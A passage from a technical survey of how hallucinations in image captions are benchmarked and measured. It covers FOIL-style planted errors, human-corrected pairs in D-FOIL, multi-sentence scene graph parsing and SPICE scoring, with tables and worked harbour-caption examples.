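The same paper introduced HAT, a set of 490 captions that four captioning models generated for COCO images. Experts marked every word the image did not support, including verbs, numbers and words for positions. The researchers had first tried crowd workers, but their labels were not good enough. The errors in HAT occurred naturally in the models' output. One caption wrongly places a cat "on top of a small chair", a relation error that neither CHAIR nor ALOHa can detect.

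Both metrics were much worse at locating a wrong word on HAT. The table gives the share of hallucinated captions in which each metric correctly picked out something hallucinated.

| Metric | FOIL | nocaps-FOIL | HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 79.0% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| ALOHa | 40.0% | 45.2% | 20.3% |

HAT's images come from COCO, so unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to explain CHAIR's fall from 79.0% to 6.7%. The kinds of errors in HAT are a more likely cause, since many don't involve objects, and the wrong objects in a model's caption may not be on COCO's list. HAT is small and its four captioners are old, but neither easily explains such a large drop.

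*FINEMATCH* (Hua, Shi and colleagues, 2024) also uses planted errors, but they are harder to guess because the model cannot rely on knowing that one of two captions must be false. Each caption contains zero to three mismatches in an entity, relation, attribute or number. The model has to find the wrong phrase, name the kind of error and supply a correction. For the harbour caption, a right answer would include (relation, "beside a boat", "in a boat").

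The scoring also penalizes missed errors and false alarms. Each matched error earns up to 1 point: 0.2 for the kind of error, 0.4 for the phrase and 0.4 for the correction. The final score is the average of these points times the number of matched errors, divided by the number of distinct errors in the model's answer and the key combined. A model that perfectly describes one of two errors and reports nothing else scores 1 × 1/2 = 0.5.

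FineMatch has 49,906 human-annotated image-caption pairs. Some of the false captions come from GPT-4, which split true captions into graphs of phrases and replaced some of the phrases. Others come from image searches that returned a poor match, or from image generators whose output didn't match the prompt. Hua and colleagues filtered the GPT-4 captions for plausibility and grammar and had people revise them. The false captions were still somewhat less plausible than the originals, but Hua and colleagues considered the difference acceptable. Given the experience with SugarCrepe, a text-only baseline would be a better basis for that judgment.

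### FOIL scores in 2025 and 2026

Today researchers mostly use FOIL to test caption metrics, and they report pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the metric scores the correct caption above the foil. *DISCODE* (Inoue, Goto et al., 2025) reached 98.2% by adjusting the scores a VLM gives to captions. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda et al., 2026) reached 98.7% without reference captions and 99.2% with four. Its comparison covers two decades of metrics, some of which appear here.

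| Metric | No reference | One reference | Four references |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | – | 66.5% | 82.6% |
| SPICE (scene-graph overlap) | – | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| CLIPScore | 87.2% | – | – |
| FLEUR (VLM as judge) | 96.8% | – | – |
| DISCODE | 98.2% | – | – |
| RIGEL | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Scores on FOIL are now so high that it can no longer separate good metrics from each other. The text-only results also cast doubt on Inoue and colleagues' reading of their result as evidence of strong hallucination detection. *VALSE* (2021), a benchmark of six kinds of foil whose makers balanced word frequencies and tested against text-only models, has a part based on FOIL. On that part, the text-only models that Udandarao and colleagues tried scored between 80.8% and 90.9%, and CLIP scored 88.8%. A metric still needs the image to score 98%, but perhaps only for about a tenth of the pairs.

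The 98% is also not comparable with the 92.9% that humans scored in 2017. The humans saw one caption at a time and had to judge whether it was correct, whereas a metric given both captions only has to rank them. Shekhar and colleagues described ranking as arguably the simpler task.

The difference matters in practice because a caption from a real captioner comes without a corrected version to compare it with. A metric might give 0.9 to a true caption and 0.8 to its foil, and on a harder image 0.6 and 0.5. Its pair accuracy is 100%, but no threshold separates the true captions from the false ones, since the first foil scores above the second true caption. This overlap lowers AUROC, the probability that a random true caption scores above a random false one, to 75%, because the true caption scores higher in only three of the four possible comparisons.

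Gomes and colleagues report both pair accuracy and AUROC on nocaps-FOIL, and the two can differ widely. EXPERT, the metric with the best pair accuracy, scored 98.5% on pairs and 92.2% on AUROC. A version of CLIP for long texts scored 96.8% and 80.0%. SPECS scored 97.0% and 74.3%, so it ranks almost every pair correctly but would still be poor at detecting hallucinations in single captions.

### Real errors, relations and links between sentences

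Planted errors and a captioner's own errors can differ in the cue that a detector relies on. Text-only models do well on foils by choosing the more natural caption, because changing a caption usually makes it sound slightly less likely. In the model-written captions that Saito and colleagues collected, the hallucinated sentences were the more likely ones, so the same preference lowers a detector's score there. Detectors that do well on FOIL score lower on captioners' own sentences, as described in the comparison of image-based detectors below.

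Relations are difficult to test by swapping words. FOIL changes only nouns. When a benchmark changes a preposition, the replacement tends to sound odd, as in "inside a plate", because the original was usually the normal one for those objects. On the spatial-relation foils in *VALSE*, Udandarao and colleagues' best text-only model scored 83.1% and CLIP only 64.3%. A captioner that wrongly puts the dog beside the boat makes a different kind of mistake, because its sentence is at least as ordinary as the true one.

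Most of these captions are also short. CLIPScore processes at most 77 tokens, which is enough for a FOIL caption. Gomes and colleagues made a set of long descriptions in which GPT-4o had introduced errors only after the 77th token. CLIPScore's pair accuracy on them was 0% because the text it could process was the same in both captions, making every pair a tie. EXPERT ranked 94.3% of these pairs correctly, but its AUROC was only 70.3%.

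Changing one word in a caption, even a long one, doesn't test how its sentences depend on each other. Suppose a true caption mentions an umbrella in its second sentence and again in its fourth. Changing only the first mention to "kite" makes the caption contradict itself, which a detector can catch without the image. Changing both mentions removes the contradiction, but then the foil differs from the true caption by more than one word. A captioning model that invents an umbrella usually stays consistent about it, so a later sentence may refer to the umbrella as "it" or give it a colour. Testing for these repeated errors requires captions written by models, which D-FOIL uses as its starting point.

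## Test pairs made by correcting real multi-sentence captions

D-FOIL reverses FOIL's procedure by starting with a false caption written by a model, which a person then edits into a true one. The errors are therefore real, and so are any later sentences that build on them. But the difference between the two captions depends on how the person corrected the text, which can create new shortcuts.

### The three steps of D-FOIL

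Lin and colleagues took their captions from ShareGPT4V, a large collection of long image descriptions that they attribute to GPT-4. They built the benchmark in three steps:

1. They gathered 410 images whose captions contained hallucinations, and marked where the false objects or relations were.
2. They had GPT-4.1 write a new description of each image, using ShareGPT4V's own prompt. It asks for object types, colours, counts, actions, precise locations and visible text, and for a double check of relative positions.
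3. Annotators from the research team corrected 200 of the 410 captions, with the new descriptions as a guide.

Each item in the benchmark contains the hallucinated caption, the corrected caption and the GPT-4.1 description. Metrics score the two captions against the description, which serves as the reference caption.

Lin and colleagues don't explain how they found the 410 captions or chose the 200. For another dataset in the same paper, they had GPT-4o compare descriptions with images and flag hallucinations. If they found D-FOIL's captions that way too, the set would over-represent errors that a VLM can already detect. They call D-FOIL's hallucinations "discourse-level" but don't report how many of them affect more than one sentence.

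### Who wrote the references

GPT-4.1 almost certainly wrote the reference caption that accompanies each pair, although Lin and colleagues call it "human-written" in the introduction to their preprint. They credit the references to GPT-4.1 in the preprint's experiments section and appendix, and the appendix includes the prompt. The introduction to the published version no longer calls the references human-written and mentions only corrections "made against a reference".

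It matters who wrote the references because models hallucinate in references too. Lin and colleagues call the descriptions hallucination-free, but no person checks them in any of the three steps. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and by the earlier estimates for those two models, about half of nine-sentence descriptions would contain an error. If the reference is wrong about something the original caption got right, an annotator who trusts the reference will turn a true sentence into a false one. Annotators who also look at the image can catch this, and they presumably did look when they located the errors.

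Even a flawless reference would bias this test towards metrics that use it, because the annotators used it to write the corrections. Suppose GPT-4.1 describes the harbour dog as "sitting inside a small wooden boat". An annotator who has to correct "beside a boat" may well copy some of those words. The corrected caption then resembles the reference partly because of the copying, and any metric that compares the two will score it higher for that. Most edits towards the reference are presumably also edits towards the truth, but pair accuracy can't show whether a metric is detecting the truth or just similarity to the reference. A detector that checks captions against only the image doesn't have this advantage.

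### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

An annotator can usually repair a false claim in several ways, and the choice affects the test. Suppose a captioner writes this about the harbour:

> A man in a yellow coat stands on a jetty. He holds an umbrella. There is a black dog in a boat. The umbrella is striped and covers him. Behind the jetty, a bicycle leans against a shed.

The dog is in the right place this time. The only error is the umbrella, but it affects two sentences. Suppose also that the man in the photograph faces the boat, and that his coat is long and has pockets. The annotator could:

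- delete the second sentence, which leaves a false fourth sentence about an umbrella that the caption never introduced;
- delete both sentences;
- delete the second sentence and rewrite the fourth as "The coat is long and has pockets";
- replace the second with "He faces the boat" and the fourth with "A red bucket is beside the boat".

The table shows each version's score against the short human reference used earlier. The reference's seven triples cover the man, his yellow coat, the jetty, the black dog in the boat and the red bucket beside it.

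| Edit | Length in words | New words | F1 | Free of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0 | 0.59 | No |
| Delete the second sentence only | 34 | 0 | 0.63 | No |
| Delete both | 27 | 0 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Delete one, rewrite the other | 34 | 4 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Replace both | 38 | 9 | 0.82 | Yes |

Deleting both sentences is the safest way to make the caption true, because the annotator adds no claim that could be wrong. But it shortens the caption by 29%, so a detector can find the corrected version by picking the shorter one. SugarCrepe's added-object foils allow the same shortcut.

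Replacing both keeps the length the same, but nine of the words now come from a person and the rest from a model, and a detector might learn the difference in style. The replacement also mentions the bucket, which the original left out. The two captions therefore differ in an omission as well as a hallucination, which is why F1 rises to 0.82 rather than 0.71.

The rewritten caption is entirely true, but it gets the same F1 as the half-corrected caption that still mentions the umbrella, because the reference includes neither umbrellas nor pockets.

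Deletion changes the content least and replacement changes the length least, so none of these pairs is minimal in every respect. Lin and colleagues call their corrections minimal but give no rule for choosing between deletion and replacement. Their annotators seem to have mostly shortened the captions, since the corrected caption is longer in only 2% of pairs.

### Injecting linked errors

A benchmark can avoid these editing choices by starting from a true caption, as FOIL does, and planting errors that affect several sentences. Wada, Matsuda and colleagues did this in *ZINA* for part of VisionHall, a dataset for systems that find and correct hallucinations. The planted errors are in 20,000 synthetic samples, which are only for training. In the other part, 211 crowd workers marked the false words in 6,854 captions written by twelve models. The 400 test captions come from this part.

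The synthetic samples take four steps:

1. Wada and colleagues start from model-written captions in which annotators found no hallucinations.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini changes words to create errors in objects, attributes, numbers, relations, visible text or proper names. It numbers each error and, if one error depends on another, records the number of the "parent".
3. o3-mini then checks and revises the result, because its first attempts often linked errors to text that didn't exist.
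4. A program turns the links into a graph and removes any cycles. It makes varied samples by picking errors at random and removing each one together with everything that depends on it.

The supplement to *ZINA* prints the full instructions to o3-mini, which include an example caption about two apples in front of a cat. Its second sentence identifies the apples as Fuji. The altered version has nine bananas on a table, and its second sentence identifies the bananas as Cavendish. The example marks the first "bananas" as the parent of the second, so correcting the first restores "apples" in both sentences. But it doesn't link "Cavendish" to the bananas, so the correction could leave a caption about Cavendish apples, which no captioner is likely to write.

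Linked errors are also less common than you would expect from the method. The average sample has 6.55 errors in 5.45 unconnected groups. Each group has at least one error, which leaves only 1.1 to form larger groups, so at least 4.35 of the 6.55 errors, or about two-thirds, are not linked to any other.

o3-mini may change only words that are already in the caption, and it has to change later mentions to match. This keeps the true and false versions close in length, which deletion doesn't. It also rules out errors like the umbrella in the harbour caption, where the captioner added whole sentences about something that wasn't there. To plant an umbrella, o3-mini would have to overwrite something real, for instance by turning the bicycle into one.

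o3-mini receives the caption and the human references but not the image, so it can't confirm that every change makes the caption false. If it changed "a red bucket" to "a plastic bucket", the new caption might be just as true.

Wada and colleagues compared the planted errors with those people had marked in real captions and found the two distributions broadly similar. This seems to overstate the similarity for attributes, which make up 31.1% of the real errors but 15.8% of the planted ones. They explain that they deliberately favoured rare types when inserting errors. The planted errors are also shorter in every category. For example, false proper names average 1.8 words when planted and 3.0 in real captions.

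VisionHall's synthetic part is a hundred times the size of D-FOIL and records the place, type and parent of every error, so it is useful for training a system to correct captions. D-FOIL's 200 real errors are a better test of whether a detector can detect a captioner's own mistakes, despite the problems with how annotators corrected them.

### What human edits can measure

Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, used human corrections to measure how models fail. Six models described 196 short videos, writing a summary paragraph and a timeline of separate passages for each. Annotators had to fix every material error and leave accurate wording unchanged. They accepted 752 of the 1,144 summaries as written and corrected the other 392, labelling each by type of error. The researchers then measured how many words had changed and whether the passages had become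 longer or shorter.

Most of the corrections were small. The median correction kept 93.5% of the model's text, and about a third changed fewer than six words. But when much of a caption depends on one mistake, even an annotator who keeps everything that is true may have to replace most of the text. One caption by Gemini 3.1 Pro described one person's two hands as two people squeezing and twisting a piece of fabric together, and the correction changed 58 of the 77 words.

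The corrections lengthened the text more often than they shortened it, the opposite of the pattern in D-FOIL. Depending on the model, 38% to 65% of the repairs to timeline passages lengthened them by more than 5%, while only 13% to 19% shortened them by that much. This is probably because the instructions counted important omissions as errors, so annotators added content. Correcting captions therefore does not always shorten them. In a hallucination benchmark, though, the added content would create another problem, because the true caption would also be the more complete one.

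The number of changed words measures how much was edited, not how serious the error was. Khedia and colleagues derive a severity measure from how much of a passage changed, but they treat its rates as lower bounds because a one-word substitution can reverse a claim and still count as a minor edit.

Corrected text can still contain errors. In a video of small objects on a white surface, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a forward camera movement for a pan to the right. The annotator changed the direction the objects roll, but the corrected summary still described the camera as panning, although Khedia and colleagues identify the pan as the model's underlying mistake. If D-FOIL's annotators missed an error in the same way, it would appear in both captions of the pair and favour neither in a ranking. It would matter more in a test on single captions, because the corrected caption would count as true.

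### Controls for a paired benchmark

Five controls would make results on corrected pairs easier to interpret. The table shows what each project reports.

| Control | D-FOIL | VisionHall | Video study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length balance | Tests a length baseline but doesn't balance the pairs | Planted errors replace words and add none | Tests a length baseline, which is near chance |
| Text-only baseline | None without the reference | GPT-4o without the image, but with the reference | None apart from length |
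| Independent references | No, they guided the corrections | Yes, people wrote them for another dataset | Partly, from other models' captions of the same video |
| Annotator agreement | No figure | No figure | Not measured |
| Labels by error type | Locations only | Six types | Types fixed before annotation |

Length is easiest to control while people are writing the corrections. A filter like SugarCrepe's would leave D-FOIL with only a few pairs. Annotators could instead write two corrections for each error, one by deletion and one by replacement at the same length. A detector that relies on length would then score much better on the deletion pairs than on the replacement pairs.

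A text-only baseline for corrected pairs must exclude both the image and the reference. Accuracy well above or well below 50% would reveal a cue in the wording. Accuracy well below 50% is quite possible with real errors, because the hallucinated sentences may be the more likely ones, as in Saito and colleagues' data, and hurried corrections can read badly. For instance, the corrected summary of the fabric video opens with someone "wiping a tiled wall with both arms down". In the D-FOIL tests, GPT-4o judges the captions without the image but with the reference, so its score can't serve as this baseline.

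An independent reference has to be written by someone who has seen neither version of the caption, and the person correcting the caption should work from the image alone. The video study by Khedia and colleagues comes closer to this than D-FOIL. It scored each summary only against approved descriptions that started from other models' summaries of the same video, so no rejected summary was compared with its own correction. In this setup, BLEU-4, a word-overlap score, had an AUROC of 0.51 for telling accepted summaries from rejected ones. This figure can't be compared directly with pair accuracy on D-FOIL because it comes from a test on single video captions.

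A benchmark should report annotators' agreement on errors separately from their agreement on repairs. Two people may mark the same umbrella as false, but if one deletes it and the other replaces it, they produce different test items. Lin and colleagues report 90% agreement, but for drawing scene graphs in their other dataset. Khedia and colleagues had a second person review every correction and found almost perfect consistency (Cohen's kappa of 0.961, where 1 is perfect). They warn that this isn't independent agreement, because the reviewer could see the first annotator's work.

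Labeling D-FOIL's errors by type would show whether a metric that does well on invented objects also catches false relations. Lin and colleagues have already marked where the errors are, so adding the types should take little work. The small size of the set is harder to fix. If 40 of the 200 pairs tested relations and a metric got 80% of them right, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 12 percentage points in each direction.

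## Turning a multi-sentence caption into a scene graph

Before a graph-based metric can score a D-FOIL caption, a text scene graph parser has to turn the caption into triples. If the parser leaves out a hallucinated umbrella, no later comparison can detect it, and if it adds a false relation of its own, the metric will count that error against the captioner.

### Parsing a single sentence

The *Stanford Scene Graph Parser* (2015) takes "a single-sentence image description" as input. It starts from a dependency tree, which records the grammatical links between words, and applies rules to produce triples. In "A woman holds a rope", "woman" is the subject of the verb and "rope" is its object, so a rule gives (woman, hold, rope). SPICE originally used the same approach.

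Parsers that rely on grammar can misread what a sentence describes. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) point out in *FACTUAL* that these parsers record leaves or a shirt as objects even when the caption says "without leaves" or "without a shirt". A metric would then report an object error that the captioner didn't make.

Li and colleagues replaced the rules with a trained model. Their annotators read 40,369 short captions alongside the images and put each fact into a fixed form with slots for quantities, objects, a verb and a preposition. A program then converted these forms into triples. Two of their conventions matter for longer captions. Objects with the same name get different suffixes, so "men watch men" becomes (men, watch, men:1). When a caption refers to something only by a pronoun, the annotator replaces the pronoun with a noun, so the "he" in "he is walking" becomes "man".

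They used this data to fine-tune T5, a language model that converts one text into another. The parser, FACTUAL-T5, had a SPICE score of 92.2 against the annotators' graphs on ordinary test captions and 80.8 on a set of longer ones. But Li and colleagues doubted whether it would handle more complex sentences. Their captions average six words, while the sentences in the long captions Lin and colleagues later annotated average about 19.

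### Merging by name

The standard way to parse a longer caption is to split it into sentences, parse each one alone, pool the triples and remove duplicates. Nodes with the same name count as the same object. The FACTUAL parser's package on PyPI, a public index of Python software, includes this method as a ready-made option. To see where it fails, take another harbour caption:

> A woman stands on a jetty. She holds a rope. A boat floats beside the jetty. A black dog sits in it. A white dog sleeps on the jetty.

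The table compares what a parser might extract from each sentence alone with what a reader would extract from the whole caption.

| Sentence | Parsed alone | Read in context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (woman, stand on, jetty) | (woman, stand on, jetty) |
| 2 | (she, hold, rope) | (woman, hold, rope) |
| 3 | (boat, float beside, jetty) | (boat, float beside, jetty) |
| 4 | (dog, is, black) | (dog:1, is, black), (dog:1, sit in, boat) |
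| 5 | (dog, is, white), (dog, sleep on, jetty) | (dog:2, is, white), (dog:2, sleep on, jetty) |

Merging works for the jetty because all three sentences use the same noun for the same thing, but it also fuses the two dogs into one black and white dog asleep on the jetty. If the captioner had mixed up the dogs, putting the white one in the boat and the black one on the jetty, the merged graph would be the same. No comparison of merged graphs could therefore detect the mistake.

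The opposite problem occurs with the woman, since "woman" and "she" become separate nodes. A parser trained on FACTUAL may replace "she" with "woman" and be right by luck. It would still create two nodes if the first sentence had called her "a sailor", and if the caption described two women, it would merge them into one.

The graph omits the black dog's position. The fourth sentence names the dog but not the boat, so a parser that processes each sentence separately can at best produce (dog, sit in, it). If the dog in the image were beside the boat, the caption would contain a relation error that the graph does not.

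A more principled way to join the sentences is to use a coreference model, which finds expressions that refer to the same thing. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) runs one over the whole caption and uses its output to combine the sentence graphs. A noun that refers to an object already mentioned updates that object, and any other noun creates a new one. This keeps the dogs separate in the graph and connects the rope to the woman, as long as the coreference model is right. When objects share a name, *PoSh* distinguishes them by a description such as "woman in white".

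### DiscoSG-DS

Lin and colleagues built DiscoSG-DS to train and test parsers on whole captions. Two expert annotators made the graphs for 400 captions, and a model generated the graphs for another 8,430. The captions average about nine sentences and, like D-FOIL's, come from ShareGPT4V.

The experts corrected machine-generated drafts of the scene graphs. FACTUAL-T5 with merging produced the drafts for the first 102 captions. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 62 of the corrected graphs, kept the other 40 for validation, and used the fine-tuned model to draft the next 94. After another round of correction and fine-tuning, it drafted the last 204. A postgraduate student corrected each draft and a senior researcher reviewed the result. The time per caption fell from about 30 minutes to 10.

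People who correct a draft tend to keep acceptable choices that they would not have made themselves. Since 298 of the 400 expert graphs began as GPT-4o drafts, tests against them probably favour fine-tuned GPT-4o somewhat.

For the synthetic part, GPT-4o first removed captions it flagged as containing hallucinations. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 300 expert graphs then parsed the rest. This model scores only 73.1 on SPICE against the experts' graphs, so the synthetic graphs must contain many triples that the experts would have written differently or left out.

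The annotation rules go well beyond converting words into triples:

- Different objects get different nodes, even if they share a name. "There are two dogs, one brown and one white" becomes (dog:1, is, brown) and (dog:2, is, white).
- Counts carry across sentences, so "a cat" and a later "another cat" make two.
- Annotators use the most specific name available, such as "cat" instead of "animal".
- The graph includes only objects that are visible in the image or that an annotator can infer from it without doubt. Abstractions such as "game" stay out.
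- Annotators add relations that several sentences imply together.
- They correct minor hallucinations and usually exclude captions with serious ones.

The rule about separate nodes would fix the problem with the dogs in the harbour caption. The rules on implied relations and hallucinations suit a dataset of accurate scene descriptions, but they could cause problems for a detector.

### Relations that the caption never states

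In Lin and colleagues' example of an implied relation, the annotator is given (cat, on, mat) and (mat, under, window) and adds (cat, near, window). This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the first two relations. The mat could run the length of a hall, with the cat at the far end. By the same reasoning, the woman on the jetty would be near the boat beside the jetty, even if the jetty were 200 metres long.

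Adding such relations makes sense when the aim is to measure how far two descriptions agree. Another caption may say only that the cat is near the window, and without the extra triple the two graphs would not match on this point.

In hallucination detection, the extra triple can make a caption look less accurate or more accurate than it is. If the cat is at the far end of a long mat, both of the caption's statements are true but the graph contains a false triple. If the cat is on a chair by the window instead, (cat, on, mat) is false and the inferred triple is true. The share of true triples then rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because the graph includes a claim that the captioner didn't make.

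It is also unclear how many relations annotators should infer. These captions mention ten objects on average, which form 45 pairs, and an annotator could infer a spatial relation for many of those pairs. Marking which triples were inferred would solve most of this problem, because a detector could then exclude them.

### Did the annotators correct the captions too?

A parser for hallucination detection should reproduce the caption's errors. If the caption includes "He holds an umbrella", the graph needs (man, hold, umbrella) whether or not the image shows an umbrella. In DiscoSG-DS, the annotators checked each caption against the image and corrected minor errors. It matters whether they changed the caption or only the graph, because a graph corrected on its own would no longer match its caption.

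Lin and colleagues don't make clear whether their annotators edited the captions or only the scene graphs. They write that annotators had to correct hallucinations "found in the source descriptions", which suggests that the annotators rewrote the text. But the stated purpose was to make the graphs match the image, and the paper describes an interface for adding, deleting and changing nodes and relations in a draft graph, with no mention of editing text. Comparing the released captions with the ShareGPT4V originals would show whether the captions were changed.

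If the annotators corrected both the caption and the graph, the two agree, and a parser trained on them learns to convert text faithfully. If they corrected only the graph, some training captions mention an umbrella that is missing from the graph. A parser that never sees the image can't tell whether an umbrella is really there, but it could learn which kinds of statement annotators often remove and leave out similar ones in new captions. The omitted statements would include many of the hallucinations a detector is meant to find.

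The effect may be small, because the expert graphs make up only 300 of the 8,730 training examples and the captions in the synthetic part had passed GPT-4o's hallucination filter. However, the model that wrote the synthetic graphs was trained on the same 300 examples and could have passed on any such tendency. D-FOIL would allow a direct test, because its annotations mark where the false claims are. One could parse its 200 hallucinated captions and check whether the graphs omit false claims more often than true ones.

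### Draft, deletion and insertion

Fine-tuned GPT-4o takes about 37 seconds per caption, and its licence prevented Lin and colleagues from releasing it. They therefore built DiscoSG-Refiner, which improves a merged graph instead of writing a new one. Its smallest version combines two small language models and takes 0.43 seconds on a single graphics card.

Their worked example is a caption about a group of people walking along a concrete pier towards a ferry terminal:

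1. **Draft.** FACTUAL-T5 parses each sentence, and merging gives 27 triples and a stray node, "image". Some triples come from general remarks at the end of the caption, such as (element, play in, narrative) and (objects, is, relative).
2. **Deletion.** The system removes nine of these 28 items. They include the two triples just mentioned, the stray node, (people, move towards, destination), and (terminal, is, ferry), which treats part of a name as an attribute.
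3. **Insertion.** It adds (people, is, group of) and (buildings, near, ferry terminal), which brings the total to 21 triples.

The deletions are sensible, since they mostly remove text that describes nothing visible. The insertions are less convincing. In the caption, the tall buildings are "in the distance" and suggest that the place is near a city. The caption doesn't put them near the terminal, so it doesn't support the only new relation between two objects.

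The refined graph also keeps "people" and "individuals" as separate nodes, although both words refer to the same group. In the graph, "people" walk along the pier and "individuals" carry the bags, much as "she" holds the rope in the harbour example. The graph also retains another error from the draft, (sky, is, serene), although the caption calls the sky hazy and the atmosphere serene.

One model handles both kinds of edit. Its encoder, the part that reads the input, takes the caption and the current graph and labels each triple "keep" or "delete". Its decoder, the part that writes output, generates the missing triples. If *y*ᵗ is the graph after *t* rounds, *D*ᵗ the triples to delete and *I*ᵗ the triples to insert, a simple program computes

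$$y^{t+1} = (y^t \setminus D^t) \cup I^t$$

and the process repeats, normally for two rounds. To train the model, Lin and colleagues compared merged drafts with the finished graphs and recorded which triples had to go and which were missing. They made more training examples by randomly adding triples to finished graphs or removing them.

With the work split this way, the larger version of the system scores 66.2 on SPICE, compared with only 51.9 when the decoder also has to write out the deletions. It scores 53.4 with insertions alone and 48.9 with deletions alone, which is about what the unrefined draft scores. A third round adds only half a point.

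### Parser accuracy

The published version of the paper, from the 2025 language-technology conference EMNLP, tests parsers on two sets of 100 expert graphs. One set is a random sample. The other, called "length", contains the graphs with the most triples, so the parsers train on simpler graphs than the ones in this set. The table gives SPICE scores.

| Parser | Random | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford parser, sentences merged | 17.0 | 19.5 |
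| FACTUAL-T5, whole caption at once | 37.6 | 32.2 |
| FACTUAL-T5, sentences merged | 49.4 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o with three examples | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| T5, 0.25 billion parameters, fine-tuned on DiscoSG-DS | 52.7 | 38.4 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on DiscoSG-DS | 76.8 | 66.0 |
| DiscoSG-Refiner, base version | 64.3 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 300 expert graphs | 73.1 | 74.5 |

Merging matches the experts on roughly half of the triples, the base version of DiscoSG-Refiner on about two-thirds, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on about three-quarters. These scores understate how often a parser gets the meaning right, because SPICE gives no credit for a relation that the parser words differently from the expert.

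FACTUAL-T5 scored 92.2 on its own test captions and scores 49.4 here, but merging explains only part of the drop. The sentences are about three times as long as its training sentences. The experts' graphs also contain inferred relations, which a parser working on one sentence at a time can't be expected to produce. A fairer test of merging would start with correct graphs for the individual sentences and measure how much merging them lowers the score.

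GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the random set (55.6) when it also received the image. For hallucination detection, a parser that receives only the caption is safer, because one that also receives the image may silently correct the caption's errors.

The preprint, which has only the random test set, reports different scores for some parsers. The 3-billion-parameter T5 scores 61.1 in the preprint and 76.8 in the proceedings, while the smallest T5 scores 30.0 and 52.7. The scores for merging with FACTUAL-T5, DiscoSG-Refiner and fine-tuned GPT-4o are the same in both versions. The change affects the conclusions, since DiscoSG-Refiner beats every parser except fine-tuned GPT-4o in the preprint, but the 3-billion-parameter T5 has the best score on the random set in the proceedings. DiscoSG-Refiner still beats that T5 only on the length set, where its base version leads by 1.3 points with a sixth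 of the parameters.

### Errors that involve several sentences

SPICE doesn't show what kind of mistake a parser makes. Lin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o compare graphs from five parsers with the experts' graphs and look for four kinds of error:

- a failure to link two mentions of the same thing, such as "a woman" and "she";
- a missing or wrong relation between things in different sentences;
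- a missing relation or attribute that the sentences jointly imply;
- a lack of coherence, such as a graph that falls into unconnected pieces or omits something essential.

A human annotator also checked a smaller number of graphs for the same kinds of error. Each cell gives the percentage of graphs with at least one error of that kind, first according to GPT-4o and then according to the human.

| Parser | Linking mentions | Relations across sentences | Implied information | Coherence |
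|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTUAL-T5, merged | 61 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 77 / 70 | 93 / 100 |
| Smallest fine-tuned T5 | 67 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-4o with three examples | 36 / 60 | 81 / 80 | 83 / 80 | 65 / 90 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 28 / 50 | 86 / 80 | 76 / 80 | 81 / 100 |
| DiscoSG-Refiner, large version | 43 / 30 | 85 / 100 | 74 / 100 | 79 / 80 |

By GPT-4o's count, even the three better parsers got at least one cross-sentence relation wrong in 81% to 86% of their graphs. They were much better at linking mentions. These rates make the parsers look worse than they are, because a graph with one missing relation counts the same as a graph with ten.

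The rates for implied information are also hard to interpret. A detector needs a parser that records only what the caption states, but such a parser will fail this test. The coherence criterion has a similar problem. A faithful graph of the first harbour caption doesn't connect the dog and the boat to the man and the jetty, because the caption states no relation between the two pairs.

The human check only weakly supports GPT-4o's figures. Lin and colleagues measured agreement on 50 samples, and all the human percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests that people checked ten graphs from each of the five parsers. With ten graphs, a rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%.

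The paper reports an F1 of 74.4% between GPT-4o and the human and calls the agreement substantial. But the human found errors in 85% of cases. If those are the same 50 graphs, a program that marked every graph with all four errors would reach an F1 of about 92%, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o can tell good graphs from bad ones. GPT-4o and the human did both find cross-sentence errors in most graphs from every parser, and that finding is more secure than any ranking of the better parsers.

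### Parsers in 2026

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current language models would very likely parse these captions better. The size of the improvement is hard to estimate because recent projects use parsers for other purposes and on other captions.

Some methods still rely on grammatical rules. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) applies five rules to a dependency tree, covering verbs, prepositions, "there is" sentences, linking verbs and possessives. *RICapBench* (2026), a benchmark for aerial and satellite images, uses a parser that handles some pronouns within a sentence. The parser can infer from "A vehicle is parked with a truck to its left and behind it" that the vehicle is in front of the truck and to its right. But it takes relations only from a caption's first sentence, and produces nothing if it can't identify the subject.

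*FINER* (2026) is closer to what long captions require. Its pipeline uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract objects, attributes and relations from long human-written captions in several stages. A second VLM then filters the results, and people check a sample. This design suits FINER, which treats the human captions as true and needs a reliable graph of the image. A detector could reuse the extraction stages, but if the filtering model rejects triples that the image doesn't support, it will remove the hallucinations before the detector can find them.

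## Scoring a caption by comparing two scene graphs

A graph-based metric compares a scene graph parsed from the caption with one parsed from the reference caption. It finds the parts that match and computes a score from them. SPICE, BSSPICE and CAPTURE do this differently, but all three measure how closely the two texts agree, not whether the caption is true of the image.

### SPICE

Metrics that count shared words can give high scores to captions of very different scenes. In an example from Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, one caption has a girl "standing on top of" a tennis court and the other has a giraffe "standing on top of" a green field. Their metric compares facts instead. If *T*꜀ is the set of facts in the caption's graph, *T*ᵣ the set in the reference's graph and *m* the number that match, then

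$$P = \frac{m}{|T_c|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|T_r|}, \qquad \text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{|T_c| + |T_r|}$$

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. Words match if they have the same dictionary form or if WordNet, a database of word meanings, lists them as synonyms. There is no partial credit. Anderson and colleagues argue that relations such as "in" and "on" are so common that they deserve none when the objects are wrong.

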